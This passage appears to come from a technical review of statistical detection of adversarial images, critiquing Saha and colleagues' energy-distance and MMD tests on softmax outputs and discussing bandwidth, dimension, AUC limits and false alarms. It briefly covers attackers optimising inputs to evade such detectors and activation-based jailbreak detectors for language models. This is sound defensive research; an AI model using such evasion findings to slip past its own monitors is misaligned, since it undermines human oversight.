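Even with a characteristic kernel, MMD depends heavily on the bandwidth σ. MMD barely distinguishes a clean set from an adversarial one if σ is so small that each activation resembles only itself, or so large that all activations look alike. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the two sets combined, a rule known as the median heuristic. They leave the best choice of σ open.

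The rule has a side effect that the example makes visible, because each test set helps to determine its own bandwidth:

| Test set | Squared energy distance | MMD², σ = 1 | MMD², median heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4} | 5 | 1.53 | 0.93 (σ = 2.5) |
| {30, 31} | 59 | 1.61 | 0.81 (σ = 29.5) |

With the median heuristic, the more distant set receives the lower score. This is not a problem within a single test, where every value is computed with the same bandwidth. But an AUC compares scores across test sets, so the bandwidth should stay fixed, for example at the median distance within the reference set. Saha and colleagues report neither the kernel nor the bandwidth they used for their MMD scores. Their activations are softmax outputs, which are never more than √2 apart, so a bandwidth of 1 would already be large.

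Energy distance has no bandwidth, but its exponent can be varied. Sejdinovic and colleagues replace ‖x − y‖ with ‖x − y‖^q, where q is greater than 0 and at most 2, and show that each choice of q defines another distance of the same family. At q = 2, the distance compares only means. In their simulations, larger exponents were better at detecting a shift of the mean along one axis, and smaller ones at detecting fine structure. When one distribution was a bell curve and the other was the same curve with a ripple, q = 1/3 made almost no errors even at high ripple frequencies, far fewer than either the usual q = 1 or a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. For a difference in variance along one axis, the Gaussian kernel clearly beat the usual energy distance, though its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

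### The scale of the change

These simulations suggest that the bandwidth should match the size of the feature that sets the two distributions apart. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, makes this idea precise. The paper, from August 2026, begins with tests based on moments, which are averages of powers and products of the coordinates. The mean has degree 1, the covariance degree 2 and kurtosis degree 4. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, and the distributions differ by a feature of size s that holds a share f of the points. Then a moment test needs a degree of at least

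log(1/f) / (2s)

with the natural logarithm. For a clump of size 0.1 that holds 5% of the points, this is 3.0/0.2, or degree 15. Halving the size of the clump doubles the required degree. Comparing means and covariances would therefore miss it.

A test that reaches the required degree can still miss the feature. For example, Kaleche constructs a ring whose moments match those of a filled disc up to degree four. The bound also doesn't apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which is not a polynomial test. But Kaleche's numerical work suggests that Gaussian functions about as wide as the feature are nearly the best probes for it, which leads to a prediction about the bandwidth.

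Kaleche tested the prediction on windows of 200 text embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes for pieces of text. He replaced a small share of each window with a compact clump of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Across 26 runs, the median ratio of the best bandwidth, the one with the highest AUC, to the clump's radius was 1.12. The middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52, but some were about 4. In the setting with the largest ratios, the AUC had two peaks, one near the clump's radius and one near the typical distance between points in the whole cloud, and either could be slightly higher.

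The median heuristic can therefore fail badly. When Kaleche distorted the cloud of embeddings without changing its mean or covariance, MMD reached an AUC of only 60% with the median bandwidth, but 100% with a quarter of that bandwidth or less. MMD with a well-matched bandwidth also reached 100% against an attacker who optimised the manipulated embeddings to match the clean ones in mean, covariance, kurtosis and distances to nearest neighbours. Detection using kurtosis fell to 61%. Adding MMD to the attacker's objective did not help the attacker, though Kaleche tried only one optimiser with one budget.

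Kaleche manipulated the embeddings directly, whereas an attacker of an image classifier can move the activations only by changing pixels, so the ratio may be different there. A defender also rarely knows the size of the feature in advance. Kaleche's method for estimating it requires examples of the attack, because it compares attacked windows with clean ones. Without them, a defender can combine several bandwidths. Gao and colleagues instead learn the kernel from data. Choosing the bandwidth that gives the highest AUC on the same sets used to report the AUC would make the detector look better than it is.

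### The effect of dimension

Activations may have ten coordinates or several thousand, and researchers have often assumed that these distances work well in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, attribute this belief partly to a confusion between estimation error and test power. The error in estimating MMD does not grow with the dimension, but the test can still lose power because the MMD itself may shrink.

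The belief also rests on how researchers set up their simulations. In a typical example, P is a standard Gaussian distribution and Q is the same distribution with its centre moved. As researchers add dimensions, they can put the centre of Q at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1). In the second case, every new coordinate adds evidence, so the problem becomes easier even for an ideal test. Gretton and colleagues had used this case in one experiment and found that power hardly declined. Reddi and colleagues consider the first case fairer because it holds constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily an ideal test could tell two distributions apart. In this case, the power of MMD fell as the dimension rose, whatever bandwidth they tried.

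A rough calculation for energy distance shows why. In d dimensions, two independent points from P are about √(2d) apart. Moving the centre of Q by 1 along one axis increases the distance between a point from P and a point from Q to about √(2d + 1), so D² is about 1/√(2d). D² therefore falls from 0.22 in 10 dimensions to 0.022 in 1,000, while the random variation between clean sets of a fixed size stays roughly the same, which makes the shift harder to detect.

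Larger samples can compensate for high dimension. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi et al., 2014) proves that the power of linear-time MMD with a Gaussian kernel approaches 100% if the number of samples grows faster than the dimension while the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant. Batches of twenty activations from a layer of several thousand units have many fewer samples than dimensions, so they are far from that regime.

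The median heuristic gave the highest power in the Gaussian experiment of Reddi and colleagues. This is compatible with Kaleche's result, since a shift of the whole distribution is a change on the largest scale, where a large bandwidth is appropriate. For distributions with heavier tails and a matching kernel, bandwidths even larger than the median heuristic's did better.

The effect of dimension on detection depends on how an attack spreads its changes across a layer. If the attack shifts hundreds of penultimate activations together, this resembles the case of (1, 1, …, 1), and a wide layer may help. If the difference lies in a few directions, the remaining activations mostly add noise, and comparing ten class scores may be more powerful.

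## The experiment on activations: reference set, test sets and AUC results

Saha and colleagues chose the low-dimensional option, comparing ten class scores per image. They presented the study in October 2019 at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision in Seoul. The paper is only five pages long, so readers have to infer some details of the experiment from its results.

### The two networks

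The MNIST experiment used the default convolutional network from CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. The stride is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. In the dense layers that follow, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

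| Layer | Filter size | Output | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 8 × 8 | 32 channels | 2 |
| Convolutional | 6 × 6 | 64 channels | 2 |
| Convolutional | 3 × 3 | 128 channels | 1 |
| Convolutional | 2 × 2 | 128 channels | 1 |
| Dense | | 256 units | |
| Dense | | 128 units | |

The published list omits the final layer, which computes the ten logits. For CIFAR-10, they used the same design with four times as many channels in each convolutional layer. They trained both networks with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. Training took 220 passes through the data for MNIST and 400 for CIFAR-10.

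The MNIST network classified 99.44% of held-out images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 71.8%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was low even at the time. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) trained a 32-layer network that misclassified only 7.13% of held-out CIFAR-10 images. Saha and colleagues concede that their CIFAR-10 accuracy "isn't high enough" and call the good detection results on that dataset surprising.

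### The procedure

The experiment runs as follows:

1. Train the network.
2. Classify the held-out images and discard those that the network gets wrong.
3. Attack the remaining images with FGSM, PGD (which the paper calls "Madry") and the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For FGSM and PGD, use five values of ε: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
4. Record the logits of every clean and every adversarial image, and apply softmax to turn them into ten probabilities.
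5. Group these vectors by class, using the true class for clean images and the predicted class for adversarial ones.
6. In each class, set aside 100 clean vectors, or half of them, as the reference set.
7. From the remaining clean vectors, draw a random test set of 1, 5, 10 or 20. Draw an adversarial test set of the same size.
8. Compute the energy distance and the MMD between each test set and the reference set.
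9. Repeat steps 7 and 8 a hundred times.
10. Compute the AUC for each class, test set size and ε.
11. Average the AUCs over the classes and the values of ε.

Step 2 removes about 56 of the 10,000 held-out images in MNIST and about 2,820 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10. Saha and colleagues discard them because a clean image that the network misclassifies might be mistaken for an adversarial one. A detector in real use would still receive such images. After step 2, every clean image is correctly classified, so step 5 in effect groups all images by predicted class, as a defender would have to.

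The paper doesn't explain when the reference set contains half of a class instead of 100 vectors. Presumably it contains half when the class has fewer than 200 clean vectors. Since each class has about 1,000 held-out images, most or all reference sets would then contain 100 vectors.

Steps 7 to 9 produce 100 clean distances and 100 adversarial ones, so each AUC is computed from 10,000 pairs. The paper describes redrawing only the test sets, which suggests that the reference set stayed the same. If so, the results don't show how much the AUCs depend on which 100 vectors were in it. Each published figure for FGSM or PGD is an average of 50 AUCs, one for each combination of ten classes and five values of ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no ε, so its figures average only ten AUCs.

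The five values of ε cover a wide range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of two or three 8-bit steps, and 0.3 allows 76. Gao and colleagues later used limits from 6/255 to 20/255 (0.024 to 0.078) on CIFAR-10, a range they said covered the values in the literature. Of the five values here, only 0.05 falls within that range, and three are larger.

### The AUC scores

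These are the average AUCs for MNIST, in per cent:

| Test set size | FGSM, energy | FGSM, MMD | PGD, energy | PGD, MMD | Carlini-Wagner, energy | Carlini-Wagner, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 98.97 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| 10 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.98 |
| 20 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.99 |

And for CIFAR-10:

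| Test set size | FGSM, energy | FGSM, MMD | PGD, energy | PGD, MMD | Carlini-Wagner, energy | Carlini-Wagner, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 5 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 91.9 | 88.5 | 94.5 | 92.6 |
| 10 | 84.6 | 83.11 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| 20 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 |

On MNIST, even a single image gives an AUC of about 98% or more with either distance and any of the three attacks, so the scores have little room to differ.

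Detection is harder on CIFAR-10, and the AUC depends more on the attack. With energy distance and single images, the AUC for FGSM is 75.9%, so a random FGSM example is farther from the reference set than a random clean image about three times in four. The AUC rises to 87.4% for sets of 20, and more than half of that gain comes from increasing the set size from 1 to 5. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUC rises only from 94.2% for single images to 95.4% for sets of 20.

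FGSM, the crudest of the three attacks, is therefore the hardest to detect here. Other measures may rank the attacks differently. Zhou and colleagues point out that some attacks mainly change how widely the activations spread, while others mainly change how the activations respond to noise.

Energy distance has a higher AUC than MMD in 18 of the 24 cells, a lower one in four, and the same in two. MMD is higher only for the Carlini-Wagner attack, by about 0.1 points in three MNIST cells and 0.4 in one CIFAR-10 cell. Energy distance's largest lead is 6.6 points, for FGSM on CIFAR-10 with sets of 5. Averaged across the three attacks, its lead on CIFAR-10 is 2.3 points for single images and 4.0 for sets of 5, but only 0.4 for sets of 20.

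This is weak evidence that energy distance is better in general. Saha and colleagues don't report MMD's bandwidth, and a different one might have eliminated or reversed the difference. They interpret the two distances as giving similar results.

The paper also gives a standard deviation for each average, but the units seem to differ between the two distances. For FGSM on CIFAR-10 with single images, it is 2.66 for energy distance and 0.03 for MMD. The first is probably in percentage points and the second a fraction, which would make them 2.66 and 3 points. For sets of 20, the figures are 0.3 and 0.009, or 0.3 and 0.9 points on the same reading. According to the paper, these are standard deviations across all classes and values of ε. But fifty AUCs, from ten classes and a thirtyfold range of ε, would be very unlikely to vary so little around 87.4%, so the figures may describe some other kind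 of variation.

### The three conclusions

Saha and colleagues conclude that their method is attack-agnostic, that it is sample-efficient, and that adversarial and clean activations follow different distributions.

The method is "attack-agnostic" in the sense that it needs no adversarial examples to build its reference set, so it is not tailored to any attack. But Saha and colleagues also use the term to mean that performance does not depend on the kind of attack or on ε. On CIFAR-10, performance clearly does depend on the attack. With energy distance, the AUCs for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner differ by 18.3 points for single images and by 8.0 for sets of 20. They report that the AUC varies "negligibly" with ε, but readers cannot check this because every published figure averages over all five values.

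According to Saha and colleagues, the pixel-level tests of Grosse and colleagues needed sets of 50 to 100 images for a whole dataset and 20 to 50 for a single class. Saha and colleagues attribute their own method's better sample efficiency to the low dimension of the class scores. However, Grosse and colleagues measured how many inputs a formal test needs to reject the null hypothesis, while an AUC measures only how well the distances rank adversarial sets above clean ones.

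The third conclusion is the hypothesis the study set out to test, and Saha and colleagues consider it proved. If the clean and adversarial vectors within each predicted class followed the same distribution, the AUCs would be close to 50%. They are far above that, so the distributions do differ for these networks and attacks, though this does not establish by how much. The result does not extend to every attack. The attack by Sabour and colleagues, which gives an image nearly the same activation as a natural image of another class, was designed to remove such a difference. The documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module* lists a fast version of it, but Saha and colleagues did not test it.

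### Details missing from the paper

Results for individual classes would have been useful, especially on CIFAR-10. A network with an accuracy of 71.8% probably recognises some classes much better than others. The clean vectors of a poorly recognised class may be widely scattered, which would make adversarial vectors harder to distinguish from them.

The paper also does not report how many attacks succeeded. It does not explicitly say that failed attacks were left out, though the MNIST scores suggest they were. An ε of 0.01 changes few predictions on MNIST, so if failed attacks had been included, nearly all the "adversarial" vectors at that ε would have come from images that the network still classified correctly, and the AUC would have been not far above 50%. Even with perfect scores at the other four ε values, the average would have been about 90%, but the lowest published average is 97.9%.

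If only successes counted, some test sets must have come from very small pools. Inkawhich (2018), in the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation*, attacks a different MNIST network with FGSM. At an ε of 0.3, accuracy falls from 99.12% to 14.11%, which means 8,501 successful attacks on 10,000 images. At 0.05, accuracy falls only to 96.05%, which means 307 successes, or about 31 per predicted class. Two random sets of 20 from a pool of 31 share about 13 images, so a hundred such sets contain far less information than a hundred independent ones. At an ε of 0.01, a class might not have 20 successful examples. Saha and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases.

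Some attack settings are missing too, among them the number and size of the PGD steps and the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The confidence setting, κ, is the lead that the wrong class's logit must have over the others before the attack counts as successful. In the CleverHans documentation the default is 0. Because the attack also looks for the smallest possible change, it then tends to stop just after the wrong class takes the lead. If only two classes have appreciable scores, the wrong class's softmax probability at that point is

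1 / (1 + e^(−κ))

which is 0.5 for κ = 0 and 0.99995 for κ = 10. An image with two classes almost tied at 0.5 is easy to tell apart from a clean digit that the network classifies with near certainty. If Saha and colleagues used the default, this would explain why the Carlini-Wagner scores are so high.

### The comparison with softmax confidence

It is therefore unclear whether the defender needs a statistical distance at all. A simpler detector would flag inputs based only on a low maximum softmax probability, often called the confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, had already pointed out that adversarial images are often easy to detect this way if the attack stops when the predicted class reaches about 50% confidence, because clean images tend to have higher confidence. Saha and colleagues did not compare their distances with this baseline.

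For single images the two approaches are closely related. When the test set contains one vector y, the biased estimate of the squared energy distance from a reference set x₁, …, x₁₀₀ is

D² = (2/100) Σ ‖x_i − y‖ − constant

where the constant depends only on the reference set. Single images are therefore ranked by their average distance from the reference vectors. Suppose the network is nearly certain about the clean images of a class, so that all the reference vectors lie close to (1, 0, …, 0). If y gives that class a probability p, its distance from this point is 1.41 × (1 − p) when the rest of the probability goes to one other class, and 1.05 × (1 − p) when it is spread evenly over the other nine. The energy distance then depends mostly on 1 − p, the shortfall in confidence. A clean image with p = 0.95 would be at most 0.07 from the reference vectors, and an adversarial one with p = 0.5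 at least 0.53.

The same holds for MMD. With a fixed bandwidth and a single test vector y, squared MMD is a constant minus twice the average similarity between y and the reference vectors. If the reference vectors were all identical, MMD and energy distance would rank single images in the same order. The AUC gap between them on CIFAR-10 (75.9% against 71.5% for FGSM) must therefore come from the scatter of the reference vectors, unless the bandwidth changed between test sets.

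The approximation is better for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where the clean vectors are probably more scattered. The distances also depend on information that confidence doesn't include, such as which class comes second. Only running the baseline on the same networks could show whether this extra information improved detection.

Pang and colleagues measured the baseline on their own networks. They also tested kernel density, an earlier detector that computes the average Gaussian similarity between an input's penultimate-layer activation and those of training images from its predicted class. The same quantity, computed with a different layer and reference set, determines MMD for a single input. The following AUCs, in per cent, are for a 32-layer network with ordinary training. BIM, the basic iterative method, is a multi-step version of FGSM.

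| Attack | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, kernel density | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.7 | 98.8 | 71.5 | 99.7 |
| BIM | 88.9 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 95.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 |

On CIFAR-10, confidence alone gives 71.5% for FGSM and 99.5% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Saha and colleagues' energy distance gives 75.9% and 94.2% for single images. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is no reason in these figures to expect the distances to have beaten the confidence baseline by much.

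Raising κ to 10 reduces the AUC of the confidence score from 99.5% to 0.0%, which means practically every adversarial image had a higher confidence than every clean one. A detector based on distances between softmax vectors would probably fail similarly, because the softmax vectors of such images lie almost exactly at (1, 0, …, 0), where the clean vectors cluster. Saha and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner scores therefore apply only to whatever confidence setting they used.

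The BIM and PGD results are hard to reconcile, because the two attacks are closely related and CleverHans builds both on the same code. Confidence had an AUC of 0.0% against BIM on CIFAR-10, but Saha and colleagues report 88.4% for PGD with single images. Their PGD examples must have been classified with much less confidence than Pang and colleagues' BIM examples, or their clean vectors must have been arranged very differently. The missing step settings might explain the difference.

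An attacker can also shape the softmax output directly, though attacks then succeed less often and need larger changes to the image. Hendrycks and Gimpel made adversarial CIFAR-10 images while keeping the softmax output's divergence from a uniform distribution close to the average for clean images. Without this constraint, every attempt succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.43. Under the tightest constraint they tried, 70% succeeded and the average change was 2.82. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) warns that softmax scores may miss adversarial inputs with confident wrong predictions, so the weakness remains relevant to detectors that rely on these scores.

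### Later versions of the design

Saha and colleagues also extracted activations from before the logits, but reported no results for them and left them to future work. Gao and colleagues later used the penultimate layer and measured power at a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of AUC. Their main experiments used sets of 500 images. Zhou and colleagues used the same layer and measure, but with sets of 10 to 50 images, about the same sizes as in Saha and colleagues' work.

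Neither study used a separate reference set for each predicted class. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) comes closer to this, building a "distribution identity" for each class from clean images before the network goes into use. The method splits the held-out images of the class into small subsets and averages the activations just before softmax within each subset. It then compares each average with that of a random batch of training images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. Swapping the roles of the two image sets gives a second collection of divergences, which the method compares with the first using a Mann-Whitney test. Because it averages the activations first, it cannot detect a change in their spread that leaves the average unchanged, whereas energy distance and MMD with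 a Gaussian kernel can.

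## What an AUC says about separability

The AUC scores that Saha and colleagues reported are far enough above 50% to show that their clean and adversarial activations follow different distributions. It is harder to tell how much the distributions differ, because the same AUC can be measured on single images or on sets of twenty, and detection can be good or very poor at the false-alarm rates a defender would accept.

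### Average power

The AUC is a ranking probability, but it is also the detector's power averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) explain for medical tests in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. In the earlier example of three adversarial and four clean test sets, the detector catches two of the adversarial sets with no false alarms and all three with one or more. Its power is therefore 2/3 over the first quarter of the false-alarm range and 1 over the rest. The average is (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 11/12, which matches the result from counting pairs.

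Most of that range is useless in practice. Nobody would run a detector that flags 40% of clean inputs, yet power at a false-alarm rate of 40% counts as much in the average as power at 1%. In the worst case, a detector has little power up to some false-alarm rate α and perfect power beyond it. A given AUC therefore guarantees only that

power at α ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/α

For single FGSM images on MNIST, energy distance has an AUC of 98.7%, which guarantees a power of at least 74% at a false-alarm rate of 5% but doesn't guarantee any power at 1%. On CIFAR-10, 22 of the 24 published average AUCs are below 95%, which is too low to guarantee any power even at 5%.

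Few detectors are as bad as this worst case, but some come close. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector that had an AUC of 89% but caught fewer than 20% of machine-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### A lower bound on the difference

An AUC does put a floor under the total variation distance T between the clean and adversarial distributions. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that no detector, however clever, can exceed

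AUC = ½ + T − T²/2

and that some pairs of distributions reach this limit. At T = 0.1, for instance, the best possible AUC is about 60%. Solving for T gives

T ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

With energy distance and single images, the lower bound on T is 0.31 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, 0.66 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 for FGSM on MNIST. These figures are subject to sampling error. The published AUCs are averages over classes and values of ε, but the bound still holds for the average T because it is a convex function of the AUC. The logits must be at least as far apart as the softmax vectors, since the network computes the softmax vectors from the logits.

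This is the firmest conclusion the scores support. The classifier's error rates do not guarantee that clean and adversarial activations differ within a predicted class, but these measurements show a difference.

An AUC does not set an upper bound on how separable two distributions are. A low AUC may mean that the distributions overlap, or that the chosen distance is a poor way of telling them apart.

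### The effect of set size

Suppose that a detector gives each input a score, that clean and adversarial scores both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and that the two means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the detector averages n independent scores, the standard deviation of the average shrinks by a factor of √n, and the AUC becomes Φ(d√n/√2). For a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives:

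| Set size | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 100 | above 0.999 |

Single inputs are as hard to tell apart in the last row as in the first, because their two bell curves share 80% of their area in every row.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues prove a general version in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). If two distributions differ at all, the AUC of the best possible detector approaches 1 as the sets grow, and the set size needed is roughly proportional to 1/T². Their example is a social media account whose posts are either all from a person or all from a bot. A high AUC for large sets therefore shows that the distributions differ, but the difference may be tiny.

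The normal model also predicts how fast the AUC should rise with set size. Starting from the 75.9% that Saha and colleagues found for single FGSM images on CIFAR-10 with energy distance, it gives these percentages:

| Set size | Predicted AUC | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | 75.9 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 83.1 |
| 10 | 98.7 | 84.6 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 87.4 |

A set of twenty images did about as well as the model predicts for a set of two or three. The model is only a guide, because real scores may not be normally distributed and the energy distance of a set is not just an average of single scores. But the gap is large and has several possible explanations.

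One possible explanation is the averaging over classes and values of ε, since some of the 50 combinations may be barely separable. If a quarter of them had an AUC of 50% at every set size, and the rest rose from about 85% to 100%, the averages would match the reported 75.9% for single images and 87.4% for sets of twenty. But the same mixture predicts 86.6% and 87.4% for sets of 5 and 10, both 3 points too high. Saha and colleagues also found that the AUC hardly varied with ε. If so, the inseparable combinations would have to make up two or three whole classes.

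Skewed scores could have a similar effect. Suppose that three quarters of clean images score 0 and the rest score 4, while every adversarial image scores 1. A random adversarial image then outscores a random clean one 75% of the time, but both kinds have the same mean, so the AUC falls to 52% when scores are averaged over twenty images of the same kind. A network with an accuracy of 71.8% could plausibly produce scores like these, because it may be confident about most clean images and nearly undecided about a minority, which would lie far from the reference vectors.

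The energy distance may also contribute, because it subtracts the average distance within the test set. When adversarial vectors are widely scattered, this subtraction offsets part of the increase in score that comes from their distance to the reference set.

### A single activation

As shown above, energy distance ranks single inputs by their average distance from the reference set, and MMD with a fixed bandwidth ranks them by their average similarity to it. This average similarity is the kernel density score Pang and colleagues tested. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a detector two years before the activation experiment. The kernel density score and single-input MMD would rank inputs identically if they used the same activations, reference set and bandwidth.

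Feinman and colleagues combined this density with a measure of the network's uncertainty. They ran each image 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and recorded how much the softmax output varied. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had an AUC of 72.2% for FGSM and 92.2% for a Carlini-Wagner attack. The single-image MMD scores of Saha and colleagues had AUCs of 71.5% and 92.6%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the networks differed, Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and they included images with random noise among the non-adversarial ones.

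Scores of this kind measure how far out an activation lies, so they can miss differences that a comparison of two distributions would find. Suppose that half the clean activations are at −1 and half at 1, while all the adversarial ones are at 0. The distributions do not overlap at all, but the AUC depends entirely on the score:

| Score | Set size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance | 1 | 50% |
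| MMD, σ = 1 | 1 | 0% |
| MMD, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Energy distance | 20 | almost 100% |

Every activation, clean or adversarial, has an average distance of 1 from the reference set, so energy distance cannot rank single inputs. With a bandwidth of 1, the adversarial activations, all at 0, have an average similarity of 0.61 to the reference set and the clean ones only 0.57, so the adversarial activations look more typical. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the order reverses, with averages of 0.14 for the adversarial activations and 0.50 for the clean ones. In sets of twenty, energy distance can detect the adversarial activations because they have no spread. Their squared energy distance from the reference set is 1, which a clean set reaches only if all twenty of its activations fall on the same side of 0.

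The single-image scores of Saha and colleagues therefore support the claim that adversarial softmax vectors tend to lie farther out than clean ones of the same predicted class. This matches the sketch they used to illustrate their hypothesis.

*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later introduced EPS-AD, a single-input detector based on MMD. The paper distinguishes this task from a two-sample test because it requires a decision about each input. EPS-AD uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images, to estimate the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. It adds noise to the suspicious image at many levels, averages the estimated directions into one vector, and computes the MMD between that vector and the vectors of natural images. As with any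 single input, the MMD varies only with the average similarity to the natural images.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, EPS-AD had an AUC of at least 99.9% for each of seven attacks, whereas kernel density on the classifier's own activations had between 83% and 92%. Much of the improvement came from the new vectors, because their length alone gave an AUC of at least 98.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, the AUC from length alone fell to 72% for one attack, while MMD still reached 100% for the same attack.

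*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) also found that EPS-AD performed well, in a test where the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. However, Zhou and colleagues describe the diffusion-based approach as vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

### Easier conditions than a defender faces

Several features of the activation experiment make its AUC scores hard to apply to a deployed detector. The first is the softmax step, which removes nearly everything except confidence when the network is confident. For example, the three-class logit vectors (10, 0, 0) and (40, 30, −20) are 47 apart, and a detector working on logits would easily distinguish them. After softmax, both are almost exactly (1, 0, 0), and the distance between them is 0.00006.

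Feinman and colleagues observed something similar with an iterative attack that continued well past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than the originals, but 98.8% had lower density in the last hidden layer, so a hidden layer can evidently retain traces of an attack that don't show up in the class scores.

Discarding the misclassified clean images also made the task easier. On CIFAR-10 these were 28% of the held-out images, and many probably lay near a decision boundary, where they would be hard to distinguish from adversarial examples. If they scored exactly like adversarial examples, restoring them would lower the AUC for single Carlini-Wagner images from 94.2% to about 82%, and for FGSM from 75.9% to about 69%. Any threshold that caught half the adversarial examples would then also flag half the misclassified clean images, so the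 false-alarm rate would be at least 14%.

A defender might welcome some of these alarms because they point to wrong predictions, but they would not be evidence of an attack. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki warn of the same bias in medicine. They say researchers should evaluate a test for Alzheimer's disease on people with memory problems, because healthy volunteers are too easy to tell from patients.

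The repeated draws create a separate problem with precision. For an AUC of 76% computed from a hundred independent scores of each kind, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Saha and colleagues' scores were not fully independent. On CIFAR-10, each class had on average about 620 clean vectors outside the reference set, and a hundred sets of twenty require 2,000, so each vector appeared about three times. More draws would have reduced the random error from drawing, but not the error from having only these images.

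The choice of reference examples may affect detection even when the AUC looks stable. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activations to recognise jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. For one family of jailbreaks against the Mistral model, the share detected on the same test prompts ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples the researchers drew, while the overall AUC changed relatively little. Saha and colleagues apparently drew only one reference set per class, so their results could have a similar problem.

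### False alarms when attacks are rare

Return to the normal model with equal variances and take an AUC of 94%, about the score for single Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10. Suppose that a system receives a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is adversarial:

| False-alarm rate | Power | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 710 | 49,950 | 1.4% |
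| 1% | 45% | 449 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 186 | 999 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 64 | 100 | 39% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector misses more than half the attacks, and about 96% of its alarms are false. Stricter thresholds make each alarm more likely to be correct but miss most attacks.

Axelsson (1999) used this kind of reasoning in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. False alarms also add up when a detector makes many decisions. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a surgical-robot monitor that makes 15,850 decisions an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 16 false alarms an hour.

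Even with a high AUC, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports single-image AUCs on CIFAR-10 of 98.2% for PGD and 97.2% for AutoAttack, but only 88.0% for FGSM. In the normal model, an AUC of 97.2% corresponds to a power of 65% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one image in a thousand were an attack, about 6% of the alarms would be real.

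The normal model may also overestimate power. For an AUC of 89%, it predicts a power of 28% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the text detector mentioned above caught less than 20%. *Beyond AUROC* made the same comparison for jailbreak detectors and found that several attack families with a high AUC had much lower detection rates than the model predicts. A few clean inputs with very high scores are enough to cause this, because they raise the threshold while barely affecting the AUC.

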